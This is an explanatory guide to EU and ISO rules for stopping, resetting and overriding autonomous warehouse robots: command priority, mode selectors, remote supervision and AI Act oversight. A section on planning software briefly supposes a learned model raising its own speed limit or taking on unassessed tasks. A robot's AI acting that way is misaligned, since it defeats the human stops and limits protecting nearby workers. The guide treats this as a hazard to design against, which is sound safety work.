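# Stopping, overriding and resetting autonomous robots: what safety standards require and how override commands are authenticated

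## Who sets the rules, and what they mean by stop, override and reset

An autonomous robot uses sensor readings to control its own movements, without a person steering it. Safety rules for machinery require that a person be able to stop it at any moment, and that it stay stopped until someone deliberately releases it. Legislators write some of these rules, and engineers on standards committees write the rest, including most of the technical detail. The main standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which handles electrical matters; and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves the robot standards developed by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a US trade body.

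### An example robot, and one stop

An imaginary warehouse robot has a wheeled base with an arm on top and stop buttons on its body. It weighs 300 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, about the pace of a brisk walk. The shift leader carries a wireless hand-held stop, a fleet computer assigns jobs, and a remote supervisor (in EU law, the person responsible for watching over an autonomous mobile machine) follows the robot on a screen. Planning software, which includes learned models, decides what the robot does next. A separate safety controller, with its own hardware and software, carries out the stops.

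The robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², so from top speed it takes v/a = 1 second to stop and travels v²/2a = 0.75 m in that time. Each tenth of a second between the button press and the start of braking adds 15 cm. At top speed the robot has ½mv² = 337.5 joules of kinetic energy, about what it would gain by falling 11 cm, which is enough to seriously injure someone caught against a steel rack.

A carton slips from the gripper and jams under the front edge of the base, and the robot starts pushing it towards a man crouching at the bottom shelf. A picker hits the red button, which triggers an emergency stop, and the robot comes to rest. A single human action starts an emergency stop, which overrides all other functions and holds until someone resets it by hand. The fleet computer still has the job open and the planning software may have a new route ready, but neither can move the robot. A technician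 pulls out the carton, checks that nobody is within reach of the arm, and performs the reset, the deliberate act that ends the stop condition. The robot stays still because a reset only permits a restart. The technician steps back and then gives a separate command to restart it.

If the robot's laser scanner had detected the crouching man first, the robot would have made a protective stop, which is triggered by a safeguard. At the end of the shift, it makes a normal stop. All of these stops look the same to an observer, but the rules differ on what has to happen before the robot moves again.

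### Safety function, safe state, performance level

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk (a "protective measure") and whose failure could increase that risk. This includes the emergency stop but not route planning, which isn't installed as a protective measure even though a bad route can take a robot somewhere it should not be.

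A learned model that slows the robot down near people is a safety function, and has to meet the requirements for one, if the manufacturer relies on the slowing to argue that the robot is safe enough. Otherwise it is ordinary software. The difference can be expensive. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) warns that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU member state. The legal categories it summarises are somewhat narrower. They concern "self-evolving behaviour", and a model frozen before delivery arguably does not evolve. A designer can avoid this question by leaving the protective slowing to the safety controller.

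A safe state is a condition in which the robot no longer endangers anyone. A wheeled base on a level floor is safe when it is standing still with the power off. Cutting power to an arm holding a heavy crate at head height may not be safe, because the arm could sag and injure someone. The designer therefore has to define the safe state separately for each hazard.

The performance level (PL) grades how reliably a control system carries out a safety function. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, defines five levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that would keep the safety function from working when needed.

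| PL | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ |

Suppose the example robot runs 5,000 hours a year with a stop function that only just reaches PL d. At 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, it would have one such failure in 200 years on average, and a fleet of a hundred such robots would have one every two years. Injuries would be rarer, because the fault does harm only if someone needs the stop before a test reveals it, but a failure rate that looks negligible for one machine may matter for a fleet. The grade also depends on meeting ISO 13849-1's requirements for circuit structure, fault detection and software development.

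The designer can find the level a function needs by using the risk graph in the same standard, which takes into account how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. For the example robot driving in a busy aisle, the injury might be serious, exposure frequent, and escape usually possible, which leads to PL d. However, a standard for the particular type of machine may specify the level, in which case that level applies instead of the graph's result.

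### General standards and machine-specific ones

Machinery standards come in three layers, known by letter.

- **Type A** standards set out general principles for all machines. ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction, is the one that matters here.
- **Type B** standards deal with one safety aspect or one kind of safeguard across many machines. ISO 13849-1 belongs here, as do ISO 13850 on the emergency stop and ISO 14118 on unexpected start-up.
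- **Type C** standards deal with one type of machine, such as the industrial robot.

When a machine-specific (type-C) standard conflicts with a more general one, the machine-specific standard prevails. Both parts of the current robot standard, ISO 10218, contain this rule in their introductions. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1, adds the condition that the machine must have been designed and built to the type-C standard, so a manufacturer cannot apply one lenient clause and ignore the rest.

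ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 2, illustrates this for performance levels. Over twenty pages of performance requirements for safety functions are in a normative annex, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow the annex too. The risk graph is in effect a fallback, since it appears in a separate annex only as an example of how to determine a required level.

Part 2 cites many type-B standards by year, which means only the edition from that year applies. For the distance between a safeguard and the hazard, it cites ISO 13855:2010, but the EU's list of machinery standards has included the 2024 edition since September 2026. An assessor who calculates a scanner's distance for the example robot should record which edition they used.

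### Which document covers which robot

| Robot | Document | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm as delivered | ISO 10218-1:2025 | The robot itself, as partly completed machinery |
| Industrial arm installed for a task | ISO 10218-2:2025 | The whole application or cell, with gripper, workpieces and safeguards |
| Industrial robots in the United States | ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | The American adoption of ISO 10218 |
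| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4 | Driving, load handling and the zones where the trucks operate |
| Industrial mobile robots in the United States | ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Mobile platforms, including those that carry an arm |
| Service robots | ISO 13482 | Robots that serve people; the 2014 edition dealt with personal care robots |

Robots that must balance to stay upright, including humanoids, fit none of these well, and a separate ISO standard for them is still a draft.

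The scope clause of ISO 10218, *Robotics*, Part 1, excludes robots for underwater, law-enforcement, military, airborne or space use. It also excludes medical and healthcare robots, prosthetics and other aids for people with physical impairments, service robots that the public can reach, consumer products, and robots that lift or transport people. Part 2 adds multi-purpose lifting machinery, such as cranes and forklift trucks, to the exclusions. Under a note in Part 2, laboratory automation does not count as medical use and so remains in scope. Part 1 does not apply to robots built before its publication in February 2025.

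The standard also excludes some hazards of the robots it covers. Both parts leave out hazards related to extreme climates, strong magnetic fields, underground work, hygiene requirements, nuclear sites, explosive atmospheres, radiation, noise, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. Part 2 also leaves out the processing of materials such as food or metal. Neither part covers the hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. ISO expressly counts warehousing as an industrial environment in Part 2, so the example robot qualifies on an ordinary working day, but it would not qualify on an open day for employees' families.

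The exclusion that matters most for this robot is mobility. Under Part 2's definition, an industrial robot can be fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform, so ISO 10218 covers the arm. But neither part covers the hazards of mobility when the arm is mounted on a platform or a driverless truck. The driving needs ISO 3691-4 or, in the United States, R15.08. A type-C standard takes precedence over the general standards within its scope, but the precedence rule does not rank one type-C standard above another. An assessor who works through two separate checklists can miss the hazards of the arm reaching out while the base is still moving, so the risk assessment under ISO 12100 has to cover that combination.

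### What the law requires and what a standard proves

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and ISO cannot fine manufacturers that ignore them. In the EU, the binding rules are the "essential health and safety requirements", which state in fairly general terms what a machine must achieve. Manufacturers may meet these requirements in any way that works, but must be able to demonstrate that they have done so.

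Harmonised standards link the two. Once the European Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a machine built to that standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's draft request for new standards applies the same principle to the new Regulation, again only for requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so complying with a standard does not show that a machine meets requirements the standard leaves out.

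A robot that falls outside the standard can still be subject to the law. ISO 10218 does not cover a shelf-scanning robot working among supermarket customers, but the European Union's legal requirements apply to it in full because its list of exempt products does not include shop robots. The law can also apply to individual parts. The Regulation's definition of a safety component includes software and digital components that a supplier sells independently to fulfil a safety function. If another company supplies the example robot's wireless stop, that company has its own legal duties.

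Directive 2006/42/EC, the older law, still applies in December 2026. The Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state, with no transition period, as Gowling WLG points out. *EU erwägt Übergangsregelung für Schweizer Maschinenexporte*, a report on the Swiss financial news site cash.ch about the trouble this causes Swiss exporters, gives the same date. The applicable law depends on when the maker first supplies the machine on the EU market, so two identical robots supplied on 19 and 20 January fall under different laws.

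The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the European versions of both parts of the 2025 robot standard, EN ISO 10218-1 and EN ISO 10218-2, to the Official Journal's list under the old Directive on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals that entire list from 20 January 2027, so the new standard gives a presumption of conformity under the Directive for 135 days.

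The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards needed under the Regulation, two years before its starting date. The draft minutes of the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) report that the review of existing standards had reached about 670 documents by April 2026 and was nearly complete. They describe the first listing decision under the Regulation as "upcoming" and a priority. Because the September listing does not carry over, an assessor should check the Official Journal for a listing that names Regulation 2023/1230 before relying on EN ISO 10218 for a machine supplied after 20 January.

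A new listing may not cover every requirement. The European Commission told the same meeting that it would restrict the listing where an old standard does not meet a new or updated requirement, and gave AI safety as an example. Cybersecurity is another likely gap. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to publish a standard on protection against corruption, EN 50742, in October 2026, and hoped to have it listed before January. These gaps affect manufacturers of some higher-risk categories of machinery, who may certify their own products only if listed standards cover all the relevant requirements and they have applied those standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body. Existing type-examination certificates stay valid until they expire, though the machine may need a supplementary certificate for cybersecurity, AI safety or both.

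The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a critical commentary, describes how the EU in 2026 removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. The commentary objects that the Regulation contains no equivalent obligations, which is fair for data governance and quality management. However, the Regulation does address AI, since Gowling WLG list a requirement that self-evolving machinery stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes.

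### "Ultimate override" and "safe mode"

Both phrases turn up in specifications and sales material for autonomous robots, but neither appears in the contents lists of ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, which name every clause, or among the definitions in Article 3 of the Regulation. The only "mode" defined there is an "internal market emergency mode", which concerns supply crises. ISO's free preview of Part 2 ends after the fourth definition, so anyone who wants to check the remaining definitions needs the paid text. Still, a safety function with either name would almost certainly have its own clause, as the emergency stop, the protective stop and the reset do.

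"Override" by itself is riskier because the standard uses the word for nearly the opposite purpose. In the contents list of Part 2, it appears only in the heading "overriding of protective devices" and in a similar heading for sensitive protective equipment, such as light curtains and scanners. Overriding a light curtain means deliberately suspending it, for instance to free a pallet stuck in the beam. A customer who asks for "an override on every robot", meaning a way to stop it, may therefore get a way to switch off its scanner.

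What the two phrases correspond to depends on what the person using them has in mind.

| Phrase | What the speaker may want | Established term | ISO 10218 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate override | A human stop that beats every other command | Emergency stop | Part 1, 5.4.2; Part 2, 5.6.2 |
| Ultimate override | One person takes over and others cannot interfere | Single-point-of-control | Part 1, 5.5.1; Part 2, 5.7.5 |
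| Safe mode | The robot halts because someone came too close | Protective stop | Part 1, 5.4.3; Part 2, 5.6.3 |
| Safe mode | The robot keeps its power on but must not move | Monitored standstill | Part 1, 5.5.5; Part 2, 5.5.8 |
| Safe mode | The robot carries on at reduced speed | Speed limit monitoring | Part 1, 5.5.3; Part 2, 5.5.6 |
| Safe mode | The robot endangers nobody, whatever its power supply is doing | Safe state | No clause with this title |

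When a fleet computer puts the example robot into "safe mode" by instructing the planning software to limit its speed to 0.3 m/s, it performs a safety function only if the safety controller monitors that limit and stops the robot when it exceeds it. A contract that requires speed limit monitoring at 0.3 m/s, to PL d, gives the assessor a specific requirement to test.

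## Deciding who may command the robot

The example robot takes commands from its stop buttons, the wireless stop, the fleet computer, the planning software and the remote supervisor. A technician who sets up the arm or clears a jam also uses a pendant, a hand-held control box with keys for moving the joints. Commands from two of these sources will eventually conflict, so the designer has to decide in advance which one the robot follows.

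Authority over the robot depends on what the command does, so a simple ranking of people and computers does not work. Even an untrained picker should be able to stop the robot. Nobody in an office, however senior, should be able to start it while a technician has a hand in the gripper. Nobody on the shift should be able to raise its speed limit.

### One position moves the robot, any position stops it

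When a machine has more than one control position, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the use of one exclude the use of the others, "except for stop controls and emergency stops". This basic rule is among the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III (section 1.2.2). For example, while a technician moves a robot's arm with the pendant, a supervisor's start button must have no effect, but the supervisor's stop button must still work.

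Robot engineers use the term "single point of control" for the rule that only one source can start a robot's motion and no other source can override it. ISO 10218-2 covers this rule in clause 5.3.5, along with local and remote control. IDEC, a Japanese maker of industrial switches, lists the clause among the 2025 additions that reflect what modern robots can do.

The interlock that enforces single point of control is a safety function, because its failure could let the supervisor start the robot while the technician is within reach of the arm. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety-related control functions to meet PL d and category 3, a circuit structure in which no single fault disables the function. According to the machinery-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition largely replaces that general rule with requirements for individual functions. An assessor therefore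 has to look up the required performance level for single point of control instead of assuming PL d.

Local control means control from a position at the robot, such as the pendant, and remote control means control from anywhere else. The hand-over between them should always start at the robot. If a supervisor could take control back from the office, the safety of a technician working behind a rack would depend on a colleague who cannot see them. The drawback is that if a technician goes home with the robot still under local control, it stays out of service until somebody walks over to it. A remote release would avoid this, but it would also work while the technician was still there.

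Stops get different treatment because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a failed stop can result in someone losing a leg. Section 1.2.4 of Annex III gives stop controls priority over start controls and sets out the requirements for the emergency stop, but section 3.3.3 exempts the travelling function of mobile machinery from it. Section 1.2.4 therefore covers the example robot's arm but not its wheels. Section 1.2.1 covers both, and requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command and that the stopping of moving parts be "unimpeded".

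### The priority table

The table ranks the example robot's commands from strongest to weakest. Each command overrides the ones below it.

| Rank | Command | Who or what may give it | Basis in Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency stop | Anyone at the robot's buttons; the shift leader with the wireless stop | 1.2.2, 1.2.5 |
| 2 | Protective stop | The safety controller, on a signal from the scanner or on detecting a fault | 1.2.1, 3.3 |
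| 3 | Normal stop | Technician, supervisor, fleet computer or planning software | 1.2.1, 1.2.2 |
| 4 | Movement in manual mode | The technician, with the pendant | 1.2.2, 1.2.5 |
| 5 | Start, or move to a safe position, in autonomous mode | The supervisor, with a view of the area | Limits in 3.2.4; rank is a design decision |
| 6 | Job assignment in autonomous mode | The fleet computer | Design decision |
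| 7 | Route and arm movements in autonomous mode | The planning software | Limits in 1.2.1; rank is a design decision |

The Regulation does not specify whether a supervisor's commands take priority over a fleet computer's, so the manufacturer must decide and should record the reason in the risk assessment. Here the supervisor takes priority because the fleet computer assigns jobs by where the work is. If the computer could reassign the robot while it was moving to a safe position, it might send the robot straight back to the man at the bottom shelf.

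In the jammed carton example, the technician switches the robot to manual mode after the reset and raises the arm with the pendant to get at the carton. The fleet computer sends the robot a new job for an urgent order, but this has no effect. The supervisor sees a stationary robot on the screen and presses start, which also has no effect. Then the supervisor notices on another camera that the arm is about to hit the rack, and presses stop. The arm stops, even though the technician is still holding down a motion key.

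The stops also need a ranking because, although they all halt the robot, they differ in who can end them. Suppose a picker presses the emergency stop and the fleet computer then sends a routine stop to every robot in the aisle. If the controller stored only the most recent stop, the fleet computer could later lift it and free the robot to move, even though nobody had reset the emergency stop. The controller must therefore store each stop condition separately and clear it only when the right person or signal ends it.

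A protective stop also overrides commands to move the robot. Under section 3.3 of Annex III, the control system of an autonomous mobile machine must carry out the safety functions by itself, even when someone orders an action through the remote supervisory function. If the supervisor sends the robot to a safe position and the scanner detects a person in the way, the robot stops. The technician in manual mode is a partial exception because some tasks require a safeguard to be off. The Regulation sets separate conditions for that.

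Section 3.3 also requires each remote control unit to clearly identify the machine it controls, and to affect only that machine and only the functions in question. This matters more as the fleet grows. With forty identical robots on one screen, a supervisor in a hurry could stop number 14 while number 41 is pinning someone against a rack. Large numbers on the robots and on the screen are a cheap remedy. The robot must also respond only to signals from the intended control units, which raises the problem of proving who sent a command (see "Which commands must be authenticated").

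Every position that can start the robot also needs a way to keep people clear of it. Section 1.2.2 requires either that the operator can make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents starting while someone is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal that leaves people time to get away or to prevent the start. The technician can look around the robot, but a start commanded by the fleet computer has to rely on the scanner. A warning tone before each departure is also sensible, because someone crouching at the bottom shelf takes longer to move away than someone standing.

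Section 1.2.3 generally allows a machine to start only through the deliberate use of a control device. In automatic mode, however, a machine may start or change its operating conditions without human intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. This exception allows the fleet computer to start the robot and send it out from its charger.

### The mode selector and the enabling device

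The table depends on the control system having a definite record of the robot's current mode, which the mode selector provides. ANSI's article on the standard, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, describes a selector that the user can lock in each position, for example with a key that can be inserted and removed at every setting. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow exactly one mode. The article lists the usual modes of an industrial robot as manual (also called teach), automatic (also called play) and remote.

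EU law has nearly the same rule in section 1.2.5 of Annex III. A table in the Slovak edition of the standard, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), matches clause 5.2.7 to the EU requirement on mode selection. Under that requirement, the selected mode must override all other modes except the emergency stop.

Both texts let the manufacturer replace the key switch with another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators, and the ANSI text mentions access codes. A code is convenient on a robot with a touchscreen, but anyone who knows it can switch the robot out of manual mode. A technician who turns a key to manual and keeps it knows that nobody else can do so, assuming there is no spare. A designer who chooses codes should make the robot stay in manual mode until the person who selected it logs out at the robot.

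Some work has to happen with a guard open or a scanner off, such as teaching the arm a new grip from half a metre away. Section 1.2.5 then requires the selector to do four things at once:

- disable all other control or operating modes
- permit hazardous functions only through controls that need sustained action, so that letting go stops the movement
- permit them only in reduced-risk conditions, while preventing hazards from linked sequences
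- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function, deliberately or by accident, by acting on the machine's sensors

If the machine cannot meet all four, the selector has to activate other protective measures that make the work area safe.

The condition about sensors greatly affects an autonomous robot because its planning software moves the arm in response to what the cameras detect. A technician who reaches across a camera's view could set off a grasp. The simplest way to comply is to disconnect the planning software from the motors whenever the selector is on manual. The condition about linked sequences matters for a wheeled base with an arm on top, because a command to the arm must not also move the base while someone is kneeling beside it.

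The control that a technician must keep holding is usually a three-position enabling device, a spring-loaded switch on the pendant's grip. Squeezing it lightly to the middle position lets the technician move the arm with the motion keys. Releasing it or squeezing it hard blocks movement. The third position is needed because a frightened person may clench a hand as easily as open it, and clenching a two-position switch would keep the arm moving. After a hard squeeze, the technician must let go completely before the middle position works again, because otherwise the arm could start moving as the grip relaxed.

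Speed limits give the technician time to react. In manual mode an industrial arm normally moves at no more than 250 mm/s, so if the technician takes half a second to let go, the arm travels 12.5 cm before it starts to brake. At 1 m/s it would travel 50 cm, more than enough to trap a head against a shelf.

The enabling device does not replace the emergency stop, because it does not latch. The technician can squeeze it again and carry on. It also protects only the person holding it. A second technician working within reach of the arm needs their own enabling device, connected so that the arm moves only when both people hold theirs in the middle position.

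### What a remote supervisor may do

The Machinery Regulation adds a supervisory function that was not in the old Directive. It defines this function as remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and gives "limited orders" to the machine. One supervisor can therefore oversee many robots without watching any of them continuously.

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III limits an autonomous mobile machine's supervisory function, where one is needed, to letting the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor of the example robot may send it out of the aisle to a parking bay, but may not raise its speed, switch off its scanner or choose a new route for it to finish its job.

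If a supervisor steers the robot round a fallen pallet with a joystick so that it can keep working, the supervisor has arguably become a driver, which the Regulation defines as an operator responsible for a machine's movement, including by remote control. Section 3.3.3 requires a remotely driven machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A manufacturer that offers remote driving should make it a separate mode, with its own selector position and its own row in the priority table.

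The function must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must send an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous requires intervention. The supervisor's orders may take effect only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. For the example robot, the supervisor must be able to see both the path of the wheels and the reach of the arm, so a single forward-facing camera would not be enough.

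This condition makes sense for starting and moving the robot, but it causes trouble for stopping. Section 3.2.4 applies the condition to "those actions", and the list just before it includes the stop. Read literally, the section requires the supervisor's stop button to be disabled when the camera or scanner fails, which is when someone may need it. Two arguments support the literal reading. The legislators expressly exempted stops in section 1.2.2 and could have done the same here. Stopping the robot without being able to see its surroundings can also create a danger, for example by leaving it across a fire exit or in the path of a forklift truck.

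The section can instead be read according to its purpose, so that the viewing condition applies only to starting and moving. Section 1.2.1 supports this reading because it requires that stopping be unimpeded and makes no exception for a supervisor who does not meet the viewing condition. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, also describes the supervisory function as "safe remote stopping of mobile machinery" in a white paper on the Regulation, although a vendor's reading carries no legal weight. There appears to be no official guidance yet. The purposive reading is more convincing, because under the literal one a requirement meant to protect people would prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine. Still, a manufacturer who relies on the purposive reading should put the argument in the technical file and, where a notified body is involved, raise it early.

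The dispute matters much less if the robot stops by itself when the picture is lost or a scanner fails. The last sentence of section 3.2.4 requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active, and the designer can treat either failure as an inactive function. A robot then moves out of the supervisor's sight only until it detects the loss and brakes to a stop. If detection takes one second, the robot travels 1.5 m at top speed and another 0.75 m while braking, 2.25 m in all. The stop button can stay live during that second, since pressing it only makes the robot stop sooner. The drawback is lost working time, because every brief interruption in the camera network halts a robot. "Stopping a robot over a radio or network link" covers how long to wait before treating a link as lost.

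The Regulation does not define "active" either. A working connection is surely necessary, but it is less clear whether the function is active while the supervisor is away. Surveillance need not be permanent, so a short absence may be acceptable, but an alert is useful only if someone receives it. One workable arrangement is to require the supervisor to log in at the start of a shift and acknowledge each alert within a set time. If no acknowledgement arrives, the robot stops.

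A supervisor who may start the robot remotely may not necessarily reset it remotely after an emergency stop (see "Resetting and restarting after a stop").

### What the planning software may not overrule

Planning software has the lowest rank in the table, but that rank restrains it only when a higher-ranked source also commands the robot. On most journeys none does, so the robot needs limits that the planning software cannot change.

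Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may modify the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. For example, neither a learned model nor a shift leader who is behind schedule may raise the robot's speed limit if doing so could create a hazard.

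Suppose the planning software learns that the robot finishes more jobs at 2 m/s than at 1.5 m/s. At the higher speed, the robot's braking distance grows from 0.75 m to 1.33 m, and its kinetic energy from 337.5 to 600 joules. If the designer sized the scanner's protective field for the lower speed, the robot needs 58 cm more to brake than the field allows for. The safety controller therefore has to store the speed limit and enforce it separately from the planning software ("Designing the emergency stop").

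For the example robot, the planning software must not be able to:

- cancel, delay or weaken a stop, whoever or whatever triggered it
- perform a reset
- change the operating mode, or move anything while the selector is on manual
- raise a speed limit, shrink a scanner field or extend the permitted area
- suppress an alert to the supervisor

It can always slow down or stop the robot on its own initiative, since a more cautious choice stays within the limits.

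Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also have control systems that do not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space. The movement space is fairly easy to monitor because the safety controller only has to compare the robot's position with a fixed boundary. It stops the robot at, say, the door to the loading dock, even if the planning software has found a clear route through.

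The task is harder to monitor. If a picker asks the robot to fetch a knife for opening cartons and the planning software complies, the robot may never leave its permitted space, so a position sensor cannot detect that it is carrying knives to people, a task the manufacturer did not assess. The manufacturer can make the robot accept only a fixed list of job types from the fleet computer and reject requests from anywhere else, which gives the assessor a definite rule to test.

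The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine can be corrected "at all times" to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify what correction involves. A stop button is probably not enough, because a stopped robot can repeat the same mistake after it restarts. A manufacturer would have a stronger case for compliance if it provided both a way to withdraw a learned behaviour, such as reloading an earlier version of the model, and a stop that holds the robot still while this is done.

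The Regulation also requires the machine to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded, for five years after each upload. Where software with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Both records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

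As with certification, a model frozen before delivery arguably does not count as self-evolving. The ban on hazardous changes to safety settings applies to every control system, self-evolving or not.

### Article 14 of the AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

More broadly, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Among other things, the person in charge must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

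Until July 2026, this rule was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

Annex I to the AI Act divides EU product laws into two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A has to meet the Act's requirements directly, while for products under Section B the requirements take effect through each sector's own legislation. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Recital 42, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, justifies the move by the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules on AI-enabled machines. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the move reduces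 the number of AI Act obligations that apply.

Human oversight requirements like those in Article 14 could still be introduced through the Machinery Regulation. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, published on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission may adopt secondary legislation under that regulation to add health and safety requirements for AI systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act. Human oversight is an obvious candidate for such a requirement.

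The dates are easy to confuse. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, has published a table of the Omnibus deadlines for high-risk AI:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as employment screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, because of the Machinery Regulation's move to Section B. FEDIL's table still names machinery among the regulated products, which could wrongly suggest that Article 14 will apply directly from 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's text of the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, but only for laws that remain in Section A, so this does not affect the Machinery Regulation.

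Part of the example system could still come under Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act treats some uses of AI in employment as high-risk in their own right, including systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the fleet computer also assigns jobs to human pickers in this way, its operator should plan for Article 14 to apply from 2 December 2027.

A design that follows the priority table would already meet much of Article 14, because people can stop the robot from several places and no software can overrule them. The design fits less well with the article's provision on overriding the system's output, because section 3.2.4 does not let the supervisor replace the planning software's chosen action with a different one. The supervisor can stop the robot, send it to a safe position and leave the job to someone on site. Anyone preparing a technical file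 should also check the current wording of Annex III, because the consolidated text of 29 May 2026 predates the Omnibus amendments.

### China's proposed standards for humanoid robots

China has started work on mandatory rules that could eventually require that people be able to override a robot, though the published summaries don't mention such a requirement. A notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), proposes nine mandatory national standards, including one on electrical safety requirements for humanoid robots, and sets a comment period of 3 to 9 December 2026.

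Most of the press coverage concerns another project, on ethical design. A summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), lists requirements for the robot to indicate continuously that it is a robot, to obtain the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and to have a one-touch control that switches off its emotional mode. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes the same control. The control gives people some authority over the robot's behaviour, but it does not stop the robot from moving.

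It is too early to rule out a requirement for an override. The Bosnian news site N1 reports in *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) that the ministry was asking whether to begin drafting the standards. N1 also reports that each project has 18 months to produce a draft, so work that began in December 2026 could run until the middle of 2028. A requirement for an emergency stop would fit better in the companion project on mechanical safety than in the ethics standard. Manufacturers who plan to sell humanoids in China should read the project descriptions attached to the ministry's notice and follow the progress of the mechanical safety draft.

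## Designing the emergency stop

The emergency stop ranks highest in the priority table, so it has to work whatever else the robot is doing. The designer first checks that a stop reduces the risk, then decides where the devices go and what each one stops, and then chooses the stop category, performance level and wiring. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out the principles of emergency stop design for nearly all machines, whatever form of energy drives them.

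### The rules of ISO 13850

Clause 4.1.1 requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the emergency stop. A touchscreen that requires confirmation does not comply, nor does a button under a locked cover. The standard's definition of an emergency stop covers damage to the machine and to work in progress as well as danger to people, so a worker may also press the button to protect a crate.

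The emergency stop must be available and operational at all times, and must override all other functions in every operating mode. On the example robot, it has to work while the robot is charging, while a technician is moving the arm with the pendant, and while the planning computer is restarting. But it must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression. The robot therefore needs a manual brake release that works while the emergency stop is active, because the brakes could otherwise keep someone pinned against a rack.

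The emergency stop has to end hazardous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone. The designer can do this by choosing a suitable deceleration or stop category, or a fixed shutdown sequence. The stop must also leave other safety functions effective, which can mean keeping some equipment running, such as the magnetic chucks and braking devices mentioned in ISO 13850. If the example robot's arm holds crates by suction, the vacuum pump should keep running after an emergency stop so that the crate doesn't fall.

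Once the stop is active, no start command may affect the halted operations until someone resets the stop by hand (see "Resetting and restarting after a stop").

The last rule in the clause requires that people be able to press the button without considering the consequences, so the designer must consider them in advance. If pickers learn that the button makes the arm drop its load, or halts every robot in the building for ten minutes, some of them will hesitate, and in one second the robot travels another 1.5 m.

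Clause 4.1.1 also makes the emergency stop a complementary measure, which means that it backs up safeguards and does not replace them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has the same rule in section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button in time, so a manufacturer cannot fit more buttons instead of the scanner.

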